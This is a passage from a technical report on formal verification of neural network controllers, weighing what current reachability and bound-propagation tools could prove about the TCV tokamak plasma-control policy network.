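where each mᵢ is a product of powers of the factors, such as α₁²α₂, and the hⱼ hold independent errors. With a single factor, the pair (α, α²) traces part of a parabola, which an ordinary zonotope could only cover with a wider shape. Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are again polynomial zonotopes, so a plant with polynomial equations causes no approximation error at this point. A sigmoid or a tanh does, because no polynomial equals it over a range. The tool substitutes a polynomial and adds a proven bound on the difference.

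A Taylor model, p(x₀, τ) + I, likewise combines a polynomial p with an error interval I. Its polynomial depends on the starting state x₀ and time τ, so the tool keeps track of which starting state each later state came from. Taylor models are the standard way to enclose a plant's motion.

Truncated Taylor series are very accurate near their expansion point, but a tool needs accuracy over the whole set. Xie and Alanwar give an extreme example with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on the interval from −1 to 1. The function becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers ±0.2i, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for x between −0.2 and 0.2. At degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times wider than the function's true range, and adding more terms widens it further. An enclosure of the same degree built from Chebyshev polynomials, which are fitted to the whole interval, is 1.3 times as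 wide as the true range. In Xie and Alanwar's closed-loop tests, switching to Chebyshev polynomials changed some verdicts from UNKNOWN to PROVEN. The advantage disappears when the plant is polynomial and matters little when the sets are narrow.

Polynomials also get large in high dimensions. A general polynomial of degree 3 has 455 terms in 12 variables and 67,525 in 72, and a tool needs one polynomial for each state. DiffReach avoids this by keeping only the linear terms and, optionally, products of a state with time. Its storage then grows with the square of the number of states, but all other curvature goes into the error interval.

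### Why the error builds up, and what splitting costs

Each cycle starts from the enlarged set that the previous one produced. A wider set loosens the network bounds and enlarges the error intervals, which widens the next set further. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools that joined a network verifier to a separate plant analyser often had large over-approximation errors. These tools typically pass only intervals between the two parts, so they repeat the mistake in the toy example at every control step.

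DiffReach passes linear expressions between the two halves instead, but the error still builds up. Shen and Chou tested it on a four-rotor drone with 12 states and a neural controller, comparing the volume of the computed set with the volume that sampled trajectories filled. The median ratio was 1.9 at the original horizon. At five times that horizon, the computed set had become infinite in 42% of the runs, and the median ratio among the remaining runs was 18.6.

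One remedy is to link all the control steps into one large graph instead of summarising the state after each step. CLIPPER can build this graph, with a copy of the network for each step, and carry linear bounds in terms of the starting state through it. This preserves relations between different times, but the graph grows with every control step. Akinwande and colleagues use the step-by-step method by default because it takes less computation, and use the full graph only where a check fails. Their benchmarks have at most 50 steps.

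The more common remedy is to split the starting set into pieces and run the whole analysis on each one. The tool proves the claim if every piece passes. Smaller pieces give tighter bounds throughout, and they can be analyzed in parallel because they are independent. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, splitting the set into eight pieces cut the computed volume from 92 to 28, while the runtime on a graphics processor rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. On the long quadrotor runs, using eight pieces reduced the ratio from 18.6 to 6.2 and the share of infinite results from 42% to 24%.

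The computation needed depends on how many variables must be cut, because cutting each of d variables into m parts makes mᵈ pieces. This is one form of what *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls the curse of dimensionality. The FABRIC method is meant to reduce this problem by also computing backwards from the states of interest. For TCV, cutting the range of each of the 19 coil currents in half would make 524,288 pieces, before any cuts to the vessel currents or plasma parameters.

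In practice, users cut the set only along the variables that matter most. CLIPPER automates this choice by estimating how much each cut would improve the bound. It can also cut the set at a later step instead of at the start. With 96 pieces, allowing later cuts made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume on two benchmarks.

### The 2026 competition

Every year, the developers of these tools run them on a shared set of problems in a "friendly competition" called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth and latest round for neural network controllers, in which four tools were tested on 12 benchmarks using identical hardware.

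CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, bounds the network by linear relaxation and the plant with Taylor models, and splits the sets it analyzes into many smaller ones. JuliaReach, by researchers in several countries, combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the plant. Georgia Tech's immrax propagates intervals or more general flat-sided shapes.

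The results below cover eight of the tasks, including the hardest. Times are for completed proofs unless the entry gives another outcome, and a dash means the report lists no result.

| Task | States | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | Violated | 4.1 s |
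| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | Unknown | 67 s | – | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | – | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unknown | – | – | Unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, smaller starting set | Unknown | – | – |

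CROWN-Reach's CartPole entry appears in the report under the name "Balancing", which is presumably the same task.

In the single pendulum row, three tools proved the property and immrax found a violation. The results differ because immrax does not support sample-and-hold. It models the network as reacting continuously, which makes a different closed loop with different trajectories. A result from immrax in its current form would therefore not settle a claim about TCV, where each command is held for 0.1 ms, although the continuous and sampled versions may behave very similarly at such a short interval.

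Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that these problems are small. The networks have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The controllers have at most 12 inputs and 6 outputs, and both maximums come from an airplane benchmark whose controller violates its specification. A tool can settle that benchmark by following a single trajectory that violates the specification. In the tasks where a tool proved a property for a whole set of states, no controller sends more than three continuous commands to its plant.

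The quadrotor is the largest plant in these proofs. A network with three hidden layers of 64 units updates the drone's controls every 0.1 s. Over a five-second window, the drone has to climb to within 6 cm of a height of 1 m and stay there. The three positions and three velocities each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, while the angles and rotation rates all start at zero, so only six of the twelve state variables are uncertain at the start.

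CORA proved the property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 3,466 seconds after splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could not prove it for the full set, but succeeded when the six ranges shrank from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which left a trillionth of the original volume. Tools can thus verify the same loop quickly, slowly or not at all, depending on how they store their sets.

Small changes to the model can also affect whether a tool finds a proof. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER and five other tools, including CORA, on discrete-time versions of the 2025 benchmarks, in which a simple formula advances the plant once per control step. None of the six proved the quadrotor property in discrete time. The discrete-time loop behaves differently from the continuous one, so this doesn't contradict CORA's result, but it suggests the margin is narrow.

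**Spacecraft docking** looks much easier, with four states and linear equations of motion. Its controller is also the closest in kind to TCV's, since it came from reinforcement learning. It has two hidden layers of 256 tanh units, or about 67,600 weights and biases, a quarter as many as the TCV policy network. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches its target:

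speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

in metres and metres per second, for 40 seconds. No tool has proved this for the full starting set. Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition.

The tools' results point to other causes too. In CORA's published results, the reachable set "explodes over time" while simulated trajectories look stable, and this happens before anyone compares the set with the speed limit. JuliaReach proved the same nonlinear specification once the range of starting velocities was halved, probably because this widened the initial margin. At the nearest corner of the full starting set, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 m/s. That margin is less than 2%, so almost any over-approximation breaks the proof. With half the velocity range, the fastest start is 0.198 m/s.

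Changing the controller also helps. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) proved docking safe over a larger starting region and more than 850 control steps. Their controllers are circuits of lookup tables, which divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each. A verification tool can read that command exactly instead of having to bound a network's output. The proofs took between 15 minutes and a little over an hour, including repairs. One of the three controllers passed unchanged, another needed new commands in 5 cells, and the last needed them in 3,309. The tanh network from the competition remained unverified. This evidence favours designing a controller for verification from the start, which does not help verify the TCV controller, whose weights DeepMind fixed in 2022.

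**CartPole** is the benchmark with the most control steps. A network balances a pole on a moving cart and updates its command every 0.02 s. Between 8 and 10 seconds after the start, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must be within 0.001 of zero. CORA proved this only after its developers reduced each of the four starting ranges to 40%, which leaves 2.6% of the starting set's volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the over-approximation grow. The very narrow target probably also contributes.

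A verification tool can stop computing steps once the set of states at one step lies entirely inside the set at the step before. The loop can then never leave the states already covered, so the property holds forever. Kresse and colleagues reached this point within 200 steps for a cruise controller with two state variables. On TCV, this argument could apply at most to phases with constant targets and a fixed range of conditions, and only if the computed sets stop growing, which proved difficult in the long quadrotor runs.

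### Training can matter as much as size

The navigation benchmark has two controllers with the same layers, plant and task but different training. The ordinary one learned by standard reinforcement learning from individual states, while the robust one trained on whole sets of states, which encourages similar commands for similar states. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the ordinary controller, and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. JuliaReach verified only the robust one.

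Shen and Chou build this idea into DiffReach. During training they penalise large computed reachable sets, which makes the sets much tighter and tracking only slightly worse. TCV's policy trained on randomised plasmas and noisy sensors, which may have made its responses smoother, but no part of its reward favoured small reachable sets. Under verification it would probably behave more like the ordinary navigation controller, in which case its parameter count would understate the difficulty.

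Progress on the benchmarks has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the same 12 problems and four tools, plus a fifth, NNV. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the four returning tools proved, refuted and failed on essentially the same tasks in both years. The main change was in speed; for example, JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model software. Faster tools allow more splitting, but docking and the full CartPole task remained unsolved after a year of work.

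### What DiffReach did in 72 dimensions

Shen and Chou published DiffReach in May 2026 and reported tests on systems with up to 72 dimensions, six times as many as the competition's quadrotor. The 72-dimensional system is a group of six quadrotors, with 12 states each and 18 control inputs in total. A spring-like force pulls each quadrotor towards the centre of the group as the six fly off in different directions.

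The starting set allows deviations of 0.05 in the positions and velocities, which are 36 of the 72 states. DiffReach propagated this set through 100 steps of 0.02 s, or two seconds of flight, in 0.20 seconds of computing time. A single quadrotor took 0.14 seconds, so the extra 60 states added only 0.06 seconds on a graphics processor. In the position dimensions, the computed set was on average 1.37 times as wide as the region filled by 100,000 sampled trajectories. Sampling misses some reachable states, so the computed set exceeds the true set by somewhat less than this.

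These are good results for a plant with known equations. But Shen and Chou describe no neural controller for this test, and their tests with neural controllers use much smaller systems. The largest is a single quadrotor with 12 states, the same number as in the competition, but a smaller network, with two hidden layers of 64 units. The 72-state result therefore shows how far the plant half of the cycle can scale, but not what happens when a network closes the loop at every control step.

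The structure of the plant also affects how tight the computed range is. Shen and Chou tested a robot arm with ten joints, which has 40 states and 10 control inputs, over 100 steps of 0.01 s. This system is smaller than the six drones, but the computed range for the tip of the arm was 1.75 times the sampled width in one direction and 1.96 times in the other. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced these ratios to 1.53 and 1.44. In an arm, every joint moves everything beyond it, whereas the drones affect one another only through a weak common pull. A tokamak may be more like the arm, since a change in one coil's current induces currents in the other coils, the vessel and the plasma.

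### The largest solved cases beside TCV

The proofs can cover more time than a TCV discharge lasts. One competition task, a cart with a rotating weight, runs for 20 seconds. But its network acts once a second, so the proof covers only 20 network evaluations.

The values below come from different systems, and no tool has handled them all in one proof. Entries include a note where a proof covers only a reduced starting set or a different kind of controller. Parameter counts include weights and biases.

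| Quantity | Largest value in a completed proof | System | TCV controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant states, with a neural controller | 12 | Quadrotor (CORA, CROWN-Reach) | 19 coil currents, plus vessel and plasma currents |
| Plant states, with no neural controller described | 72 | Six coupled quadrotors (Shen and Chou) | As above |
| Uncertain starting states, with a neural controller | 6 | Quadrotor | Not yet defined; potentially all of them |
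| Controller inputs | 12 | Quadrotor | 92 measurements, plus targets |
| Continuous commands to the plant | 3 | Quadrotor, attitude control | 19 voltages |
| Network parameters | About 67,600, for a reduced starting set | Docking (JuliaReach) | 266,280 |
| Control steps, neural network | 500, for a reduced starting set | CartPole (CORA) | 10,000 per second |
| Control steps, lookup-table controller | More than 850 | Docking (Kresse and colleagues) | As above |

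## Bounding what the policy network can output

Each cycle of a closed-loop proof starts by bounding the commands that the network can give for a set of inputs. The TCV actor is a fixed formula with no memory and no plasma physics in it. Its size is ordinary for network verification, and its functions are easy to bound except for a normalisation step near the input.

### The actor, layer by layer

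The input y, which holds the measurements and the targets, first passes through a linear layer that turns it into 256 numbers, z = W₁y + b₁. A step called LayerNorm then rescales these numbers as a group:

LN(z)ᵢ = gᵢ (zᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + cᵢ.

Here μ is the mean of the 256 numbers and σ² is their variance. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and training sets the scale gᵢ and offset cᵢ of each unit.

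A hyperbolic tangent (tanh) squeezes each result to between −1 and 1. Three more layers of 256 units follow. Each one multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a bias to every sum and applies the exponential linear unit, or ELU:

ELU(x) = x if x > 0, and eˣ − 1 if x ≤ 0.

The network has 1,024 hidden units, 256 with a tanh activation and 768 with an ELU. A final linear layer outputs a mean and a spread for each action, but TCV received only the mean.

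These layers account exactly for the 266,280 parameters that Degrave and colleagues report:

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First linear layer | (226 + 1) × 256 | 58,112 |
| LayerNorm | 2 × 256 | 512 |
| Three ELU layers | 3 × (256 + 1) × 256 | 197,376 |
| Output layer | (256 + 1) × 2 × 20 | 10,280 |
| Total | | 266,280 |

The 226 inputs and 20 actions in this table are inferred from the total parameter count. Tracey and colleagues list only 19 voltage commands, but the total requires 20 actions if the layers are as described. Every layer except the last has a parameter count that is a multiple of 256. In the last layer, each action takes 514 parameters, two more than a multiple of 256. The total is 40 more than a multiple of 256, which gives 20 actions. With 19, the first layer would need 58,626 parameters, which is not a multiple of 256.

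One possible explanation is that the control system ignored an output channel. The number of inputs is a little less certain than the number of actions, because there would be 228 inputs if LayerNorm had no trained scale and offset.

The number of layers also needs checking, because Degrave and colleagues call the actor a "four-layer" network in the text but list three hidden layers in a table. Their size comparison includes feedforward critics with the same structure as the actor, at widths w of 256, 512 and 1,024 units. The formula 3w² + 273w + 1 gives the exact parameter count reported for each width. The coefficient of w² is the number of layers that connect one set of w units to another, so there are three such layers, which agrees with the table.

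Inspecting the weights would settle all of this, but they have not been published. Degrave and colleagues released the experimental data behind their figures and the code that computes targets, rewards and terminations, which does not define the network. An open-source version of the learning algorithm exists, and EPFL licenses the simulator. Unless DeepMind or EPFL shares the weights, an outsider can verify only a retrained copy. That copy would be a fair test of the verification tools because it would have the same layers and probably similar behaviour, but a proof about its weights would not apply to the network that ran on TCV.

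### Enclosing an ELU between two lines

A verification tool can carry linear bounds through a linear layer without error, but not through a curved function such as ELU. For those functions it uses linear relaxation, which replaces the curve with two straight lines, one on or above it and one on or below it, over the whole range of values that can reach that unit.

ELU is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases from left to right, and this makes the two lines easy to find. The chord between the curve's endpoints lies on or above the curve, and any tangent lies on or below it. Suppose a unit's input can be anything from −1 to 1. ELU(−1) is −0.632 and ELU(1) is 1, so the chord is

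0.184 + 0.816x.

The tangent at zero is x, so at x = 0 the lower line gives the correct value of 0, while the upper line gives 0.184. If the input ranges only from −0.1 to 0.1, which is ten times narrower, the upper line gives 0.0024 at zero, making the gap 76 times smaller.

This is why the width of the input set matters so much, and why ELU has an advantage over ReLU, the function max(x, 0) that many verification tools specialise in. ReLU has a corner at zero, where the same narrowing reduces its gap only from 0.5 to 0.05. ReLU's advantage is that it is perfectly straight on both sides of the corner, whereas ELU is straight only for positive inputs.

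Tanh takes slightly more work because it curves upwards below zero and downwards above it. When the range includes zero, the chord can cut through the curve, so a tool may have to use tangents for both the upper and lower bounds. Leading tools have handled tanh for years.

### Working backwards from a voltage

A method called CROWN carries these lines through a whole network. To find the lowest voltage that one coil could receive, it starts at the output, where the voltage is an exact weighted sum of the last 256 ELU values. It replaces each of those values with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. The result is a lower bound that is linear in the inputs to those ELUs. These inputs are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's values, so the method can make the same substitution again. After passing back through every layer, it has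 a bound in terms of the network's own inputs:

V(y) ≥ a·y + b for every y in the input box.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives the formula for the last step, so no search is needed. The right-hand side is smallest when every input with a positive coefficient takes its lowest value and every input with a negative coefficient takes its highest. An upper bound on the voltage works the same way with the lines exchanged.

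Going backwards preserves relations between units that separate ranges would lose. Take a toy network in which two units both compute ELU(x) and the output is their difference. The true output is always zero. If x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, each unit lies between −0.095 and 0.1, and subtracting these ranges puts the output anywhere within ±0.195. CROWN subtracts the lines instead. For the lower bound, it obtains

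x − (0.0024 + 0.976x) = 0.024x − 0.0024,

which is never below −0.0048. The upper bound is 0.0048, so the computed range is 40 times narrower.

The lines for each unit depend on the range of values that can reach it, so a tool has to bound the hidden units layer by layer before it can bound the voltages. For the actor's three ELU layers, this takes roughly 200 million multiplications, several hundred times as many as running the network once, which a graphics processor can still do quickly. An improved version, α-CROWN, also adjusts the lower lines by gradient ascent, since the choice of tangent point can affect how tight the final bound is.

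The actor's tanh layer bounds the voltages even without any limit on the inputs, because it always passes 256 numbers between −1 and 1 to the first ELU layer. But the bound may be too loose to be useful. For random weights with a standard deviation of about 1/16, the usual starting size for a layer with 256 inputs, plain ranges give worst cases of about ±12 going into the first ELU layer, ±70 into the second and ±400 into the third, although the values that actually occur are usually around 1 or smaller. Training changes the weights, so the real figures would differ. Useful voltage bounds will almost certainly require a limited set of inputs.

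### Splitting when the first bound is too loose

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a command never exceeds 500 volts, and CROWN returns an upper bound of 540. This bound doesn't show whether the command can exceed the limit. Branch-and-bound can resolve such cases by splitting the problem into smaller pieces and bounding each one. It keeps splitting the pieces whose bounds are above 500 volts until none remain, it finds a real violation, or it runs out of time. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of pieces at once.

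Cutting the input box into smaller pieces, the natural choice for a network with only a few inputs, works badly for the TCV actor because it takes 92 measurements. Halving the range of each measurement would make about 5 × 10²⁷ pieces. The targets need no cuts because their values are known at each control step.

The alternative is to split the range of a hidden unit. For an ELU with inputs from −1 to 1, the chord and the tangent parallel to it are 0.202 apart everywhere. If the tool splits this range at zero, the bounds become exact on the positive half and are only 0.078 apart on the negative half. The tool then has to analyze two versions of the network, one for each half, and every further split can double the number of versions. Good tools split the units whose error affects the final bound most.

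Splitting a ReLU unit's input range at zero removes the unit's error, so a tool can in principle decide any claim about a ReLU network, given enough time and exact arithmetic. An ELU is curved for negative inputs, so splitting can shrink its error there but never fully remove it. A tool can still prove a claim that is true with some margin, but it might never prove one that is only just true.

Splitting methods are still improving. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes Clip-and-Verify, an addition to the α,β-CROWN tool that cuts away the parts of a piece that cannot contain a violation, leaving less for later splits to cover. When the tool's developers used Clip-and-Verify to verify neural Lyapunov functions, which certify stability, it could reduce both the problem size and the running time by more than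 half.

### The division inside LayerNorm

An ELU has one input, so a verification tool can bound it with two straight lines, one above the curve and one below. Each output of the actor's LayerNorm depends on all 256 numbers from the first layer, because they all affect the mean and the variance. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it adds no error. For the rest, the tool has to compute approximate bounds on 256 squares, a square root, a reciprocal and 256 products, and the errors add up.

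The more serious problem is that the numerator and denominator change together. If a LayerNorm has two units with inputs t and −t, for some positive t, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is t. Without ε and the trained scale and offset, the outputs are therefore always 1 and −1. But if t ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, a tool that bounds the numerator and denominator separately divides one range by the other and gets a range of 0.82 to 1.22 for the first output. The entire width of that range is error, and because it enters at the beginning of the network, every later layer can amplify it.

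The division causes the most trouble when the variance can come close to zero. The reciprocal is then very large, and a tiny change in a sensor reading could in principle produce a large change in the normalised values. But however small the variance is, a normalised value in a group of 256 cannot exceed √255, or about 16, in magnitude before the trained scale and offset are applied. The tanh that follows then limits the magnitude to 1.

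Narrow input sets also make LayerNorm easier to bound. If a tool can show that the standard deviation stays within 1% of some value, it can treat LayerNorm as a fixed linear map with an error of about 1% in each normalised value. Whether the sets in a TCV proof would be narrow enough depends on how far the measurements can vary at a given moment and on the trained weights, which determine how close the variance comes to zero.

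Benchmark designers have tended to avoid LayerNorm. Transformers normally use it, but the α,β-CROWN team replaced it with batch normalisation in the two small vision transformers it contributed to the verification competition. Batch normalisation uses a mean and variance stored during training, so after training it is a fixed linear map that a tool can merge into a neighbouring layer. Anyone retraining the TCV policy could make the same replacement, and should probably try it, but the result would no longer be the original design.

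### What the 2026 tools accept

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for open-loop verification, separate from the closed-loop competition that includes the quadrotor and docking tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools, up from seven in 2025. α,β-CROWN won in both years.

None of the 13 tools' descriptions mentions ELU or LayerNorm. This is weak evidence that the tools lack them, since most of the descriptions give only examples of supported functions. The α,β-CROWN team lists ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, trigonometric functions and pooling, and says the tool also handles transformers and general computation graphs, meaning any function built from supported operations. PyRAT, which came third, also handles transformers, and its developers include sigmoid and softmax among its supported functions. Bright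 currently accepts only ReLU activations, so it would need new code for this actor.

A tool that lacks ELU but has ReLU and the exponential can build it exactly:

ELU(x) = ReLU(x) + exp(−ReLU(−x)) − 1.

The formula is exact, but relaxing each part separately gives looser bounds. For inputs from −1 to 1, the upper bound at zero is 0.5, compared with 0.184 from the chord. A dedicated rule using the chord and tangent would be better. LayerNorm can likewise be built from means, squares, roots and divisions, with the larger errors described above.

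Writing such rules should not take long. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write vibecheck, the second-place tool, over two months. Making sure that a new rule is sound is harder, because one wrong line in a LayerNorm relaxation could invalidate every proof that uses it. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One entrant, ACT, compares its computed bounds with sampled runs of the network to catch such mistakes. The TCV actor would need the same kind of testing, which can reveal an unsound rule but cannot prove that a rule is sound.

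The actor's size is not a problem by the competition's standards. The figures below compare the TCV actor with some of the 2026 benchmarks. The tools did not necessarily answer every question about the networks listed.

| Network | Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Nonlinear parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve | Certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | ReLU |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | ReLU |
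| ViT | Image classification | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Softmax and others |
| LinearizeNN | Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | ReLU and others |
| TCV actor | Plasma control | 266,280 | 92 measurements, with targets fixed | LayerNorm, tanh, ELU |
| Dist Shift | Detecting unfamiliar data | 342,000–855,000 | 792 | ReLU, sigmoid |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | ReLU, max pooling |

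Dist Shift is probably the closest match, because its networks are fully connected, somewhat larger than the actor and partly smooth. The networks from control problems are much smaller or have only a few inputs.

The competition's problems for large networks are usually narrow. For the vision transformers, the tool has 100 seconds to prove that an image's classification stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its full range. The competition therefore gives reason for optimism about bounding the policy network's output over small regions around a given TCV input. It is much weaker evidence that one bound could be proved for everything the sensors might read in a discharge.

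### Facts about the actor that look provable now

For anyone who has the network's weights, a voltage range should be the easiest result to obtain. An engineer could take the measurements recorded at one moment of a discharge, let each vary by its sensor noise, and compute the highest and lowest voltage the network could command for each of the 19 coils. Nobody appears to have published such a calculation for this network, so its ease is a judgement based on the network's size and structure. If a first attempt fails, LayerNorm is the most likely cause.

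The next candidate is local sensitivity, meaning that a small change in the measurements changes a coil's command by at most a stated multiple of that change. ELU and tanh have no corners, so the network has a well-defined slope at every input, and a tool can bound that slope over a box of inputs. A tool can also compare two copies of the network that receive slightly different inputs. Until recently, the competition's standard language for properties could not express such a comparison. Ladner and colleagues report that the new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe several networks and repeated uses of the same one. PyRAT already supports this version.

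A tool could also check a more specific claim, that the policy requests a large voltage whenever a coil current changes sign. The policy learned to do this to keep TCV's power supplies from sticking. The tool would check the claim over a box of inputs with the coil current near zero. The network's output is continuous, so it cannot jump from a large positive voltage to a large negative one. If some inputs in a box call for the first and others call for the second, the command must be zero somewhere in that box, and the claim is false. The engineer would have to state the claim separately for rising and falling currents, in boxes that leave out the situations in between.

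It should also be possible to check whether the network pushes the plasma in the right direction. A linearised plasma model can predict how a small upward movement of the plasma changes the 92 measurements. A tool could then bound how the command to the vertical-control coil responds to that pattern of changes, and prove that the response always pushes the plasma back.

Even this last result would not show that the plasma is stable, because a push in the right direction can be too weak or arrive too late. A low sensitivity bound would not show stability either. It means that sensor noise has little effect on the coils, but a strongly elongated plasma drifts noticeably further between commands, and a controller that responds too gently will lose it. How strong the response has to be depends on the coils, the vessel and the plasma, so it can't be determined from the network's weights alone.

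## Ninety-two measurements in place of a known state

A proof that the network responds strongly enough has to connect the network's inputs to the plasma's state. Most closed-loop tools assume that connection. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, for example, the standard controller is u = π(x), a function of the plant state itself. On TCV nobody knows the plant state during a discharge, and the policy network works from sensor readings that don't include the plasma's position or shape.

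### What goes into the network

| Input | Numbers | What it measures or specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Flux loops | 34 | Magnetic flux through a loop of wire |
| Magnetic probes | 38 | Magnetic field at one place, in one direction |
| Coil currents | 19 | Current in each control coil |
| Ohmic difference | 1 | Difference between two currents already in the list |
| Targets | 134, if the network has 226 inputs | Desired shape, plasma current and other goals |

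The last number follows from the 226 total inputs implied by the actor's parameter count. The 32 outline points take up 64 of the 134 inputs, the plasma current at least one, and the point where the plasma touches the wall or meets an X-point at least two. Most of the others are probably for X-points and "legs", the branches of the boundary that run from an X-point to the wall. Degrave and colleagues list both among the shape targets in their 2023 slides, and also mention 20 actions, which agrees with the parameter count.

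The network reads only the coil currents directly and has to infer the rest of the plant state. A ring of probes around the plasma gives the total current inside the ring, by Ampère's law. If the plasma rises, the field grows stronger at the upper probes and weaker at the lower ones. The pressure and the current profile (how the current is spread across the plasma) are harder to infer because different profiles can produce similar fields outside the plasma.

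Wang and colleagues, who built the network that turns target shapes into coil currents on TCV, formally define a full-information version of the problem in which a controller may use the shape, the currents in all the conductors, the voltage that the plasma induces and the profile parameters. In their notation, the reinforcement-learned controller gets only an observation o = O(I, θ), where I is the conductor currents and θ is the plasma parameters. Their own controller gets the missing quantities from LIUQE, TCV's reconstruction code, which can estimate the vessel currents and the plasma parameters from the measurements.

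The learned controller has no separate state-reconstruction step. Degrave and colleagues describe it as having an "internalized state reconstruction", but a proof only needs to establish which voltages the network commands in each plant state, which can be done without locating that reconstruction in the weights.

### The map from currents to readings

The physics of the sensors is simple. For a flux loop at radius R_k and height Z_k, the reading is

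ψ_k = Σⱼ M_kj Iⱼ + ∫ G(R_k, Z_k; R, Z) j(R, Z) dR dZ.

Here Iⱼ is the current in coil or vessel element j, and M_kj is the flux that one ampere in that element sends through the loop. The function j(R, Z) is the plasma's current density, and G gives the flux from a thin ring of current at (R, Z). A probe reading has the same form with different coefficients. These coefficients depend only on geometry, so an engineer can compute them once for the whole machine.

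Putting all 92 readings into one list y gives

y = C I + D j + v,

where C and D are fixed matrices, j now lists the plasma current in each cell of a grid, and v is the sensor noise. The map is linear in I and j, but j itself depends on the conductor currents, the total plasma current, the pressure and the central safety factor. The simulator finds it by solving the Grad–Shafranov equation, and this is where all the nonlinearity in the sensor map comes from.

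The plasma's electrical resistance does not appear in the map. It affects how fast the plasma current changes but cannot be determined from a single set of readings. A network without memory therefore cannot detect an unusual resistance, and a proof has to show that the same response works for every resistance in the range.

A verifier can now join the sensor map to the network. With r_k for the targets at control step k, the commanded voltages are

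u_k = π(C I + D j + v_k, r_k).

This expression is a function of the plant state, the plasma parameters and the noise, so it can take the place of π(x) in the tools. A tool such as α,β-CROWN can handle a function that combines a neural network with a description of sensors. Because the readings arrive slightly late, the formula must use a slightly earlier state.

The linear part of the map costs nothing in accuracy. The network's first layer is linear too, and two linear maps in a row make one linear map. If W_y is the part of the first layer's weights that acts on the readings, and W_r the part that acts on the targets, the 256 numbers that reach LayerNorm are

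z = (W_y C) I + (W_y D) j + W_y v + (W_r r + b₁).

Only j needs an approximate bound before LayerNorm.

Joining the two parts also handles ambiguous readings. If two different plasmas produce the same 92 measurements, the network outputs the same voltages for both. A safety proof for the composed model succeeds only if those voltages keep both plasmas safe.

### Why 92 readings do not mean 92 dimensions

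Halving the range of each of the 92 measurements would split the input space into 2^92 pieces, far too many for any proof that relies on splitting. But the measurements cannot vary independently because, apart from noise, they are functions of the plant state and have no more degrees of freedom than it does.

Suppose that only the plasma's height is uncertain, by 1 cm either way, and that each of the 72 magnetic readings changes in proportion to it. All the possible combinations of readings then lie on one line segment. A tool that stores a separate range for each reading would need 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, pieces to cut every range in half, while a tool that works from the range of heights would need only two.

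The bounds are also tighter. Suppose a first-layer unit adds up the 72 readings, each contributing at most 1 in size with a random sign. With separate ranges, the tool has to allow for all 72 contributions having the same sign, which gives ±72. In reality the readings all follow the height and their contributions mostly cancel, so the range is typically about ±8.5, the square root of 72.

A proof over plant states has to cover the 19 coil currents, the plasma current, the uncertain plasma parameters and every vessel current in the model. If the model divides the vessel finely, that total could exceed the 92 measurements, so the problem may still be large after composing the sensor map with the network. With this composition, adding sensors enlarges the problem only through their noise.

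The same holds for controllers that read more than one time step. In four scenarios of the simulated MAST Upgrade task in *Praxist*, the controller receives 32 flux-loop readings, 32 pickup-coil readings, 12 coil currents, the last 12 voltage commands and the targets. Each observation stacks two such frames, for a total of 182 to 194 numbers. A proof would have to carry some information over from the previous step, but it would not need to treat all those numbers as independent. A fifth scenario, labelled "certification", gives the controller the full simulator state without noise, as most verification tools assume.

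### How much noise a proof has to allow

Tracey and colleagues apply fresh noise at every control step, which adds 91 independent variables per step, not counting the redundant ohmic difference. If a tool stores its sets as zonotopes, each step adds 91 generators, and the tool soon has to merge them.

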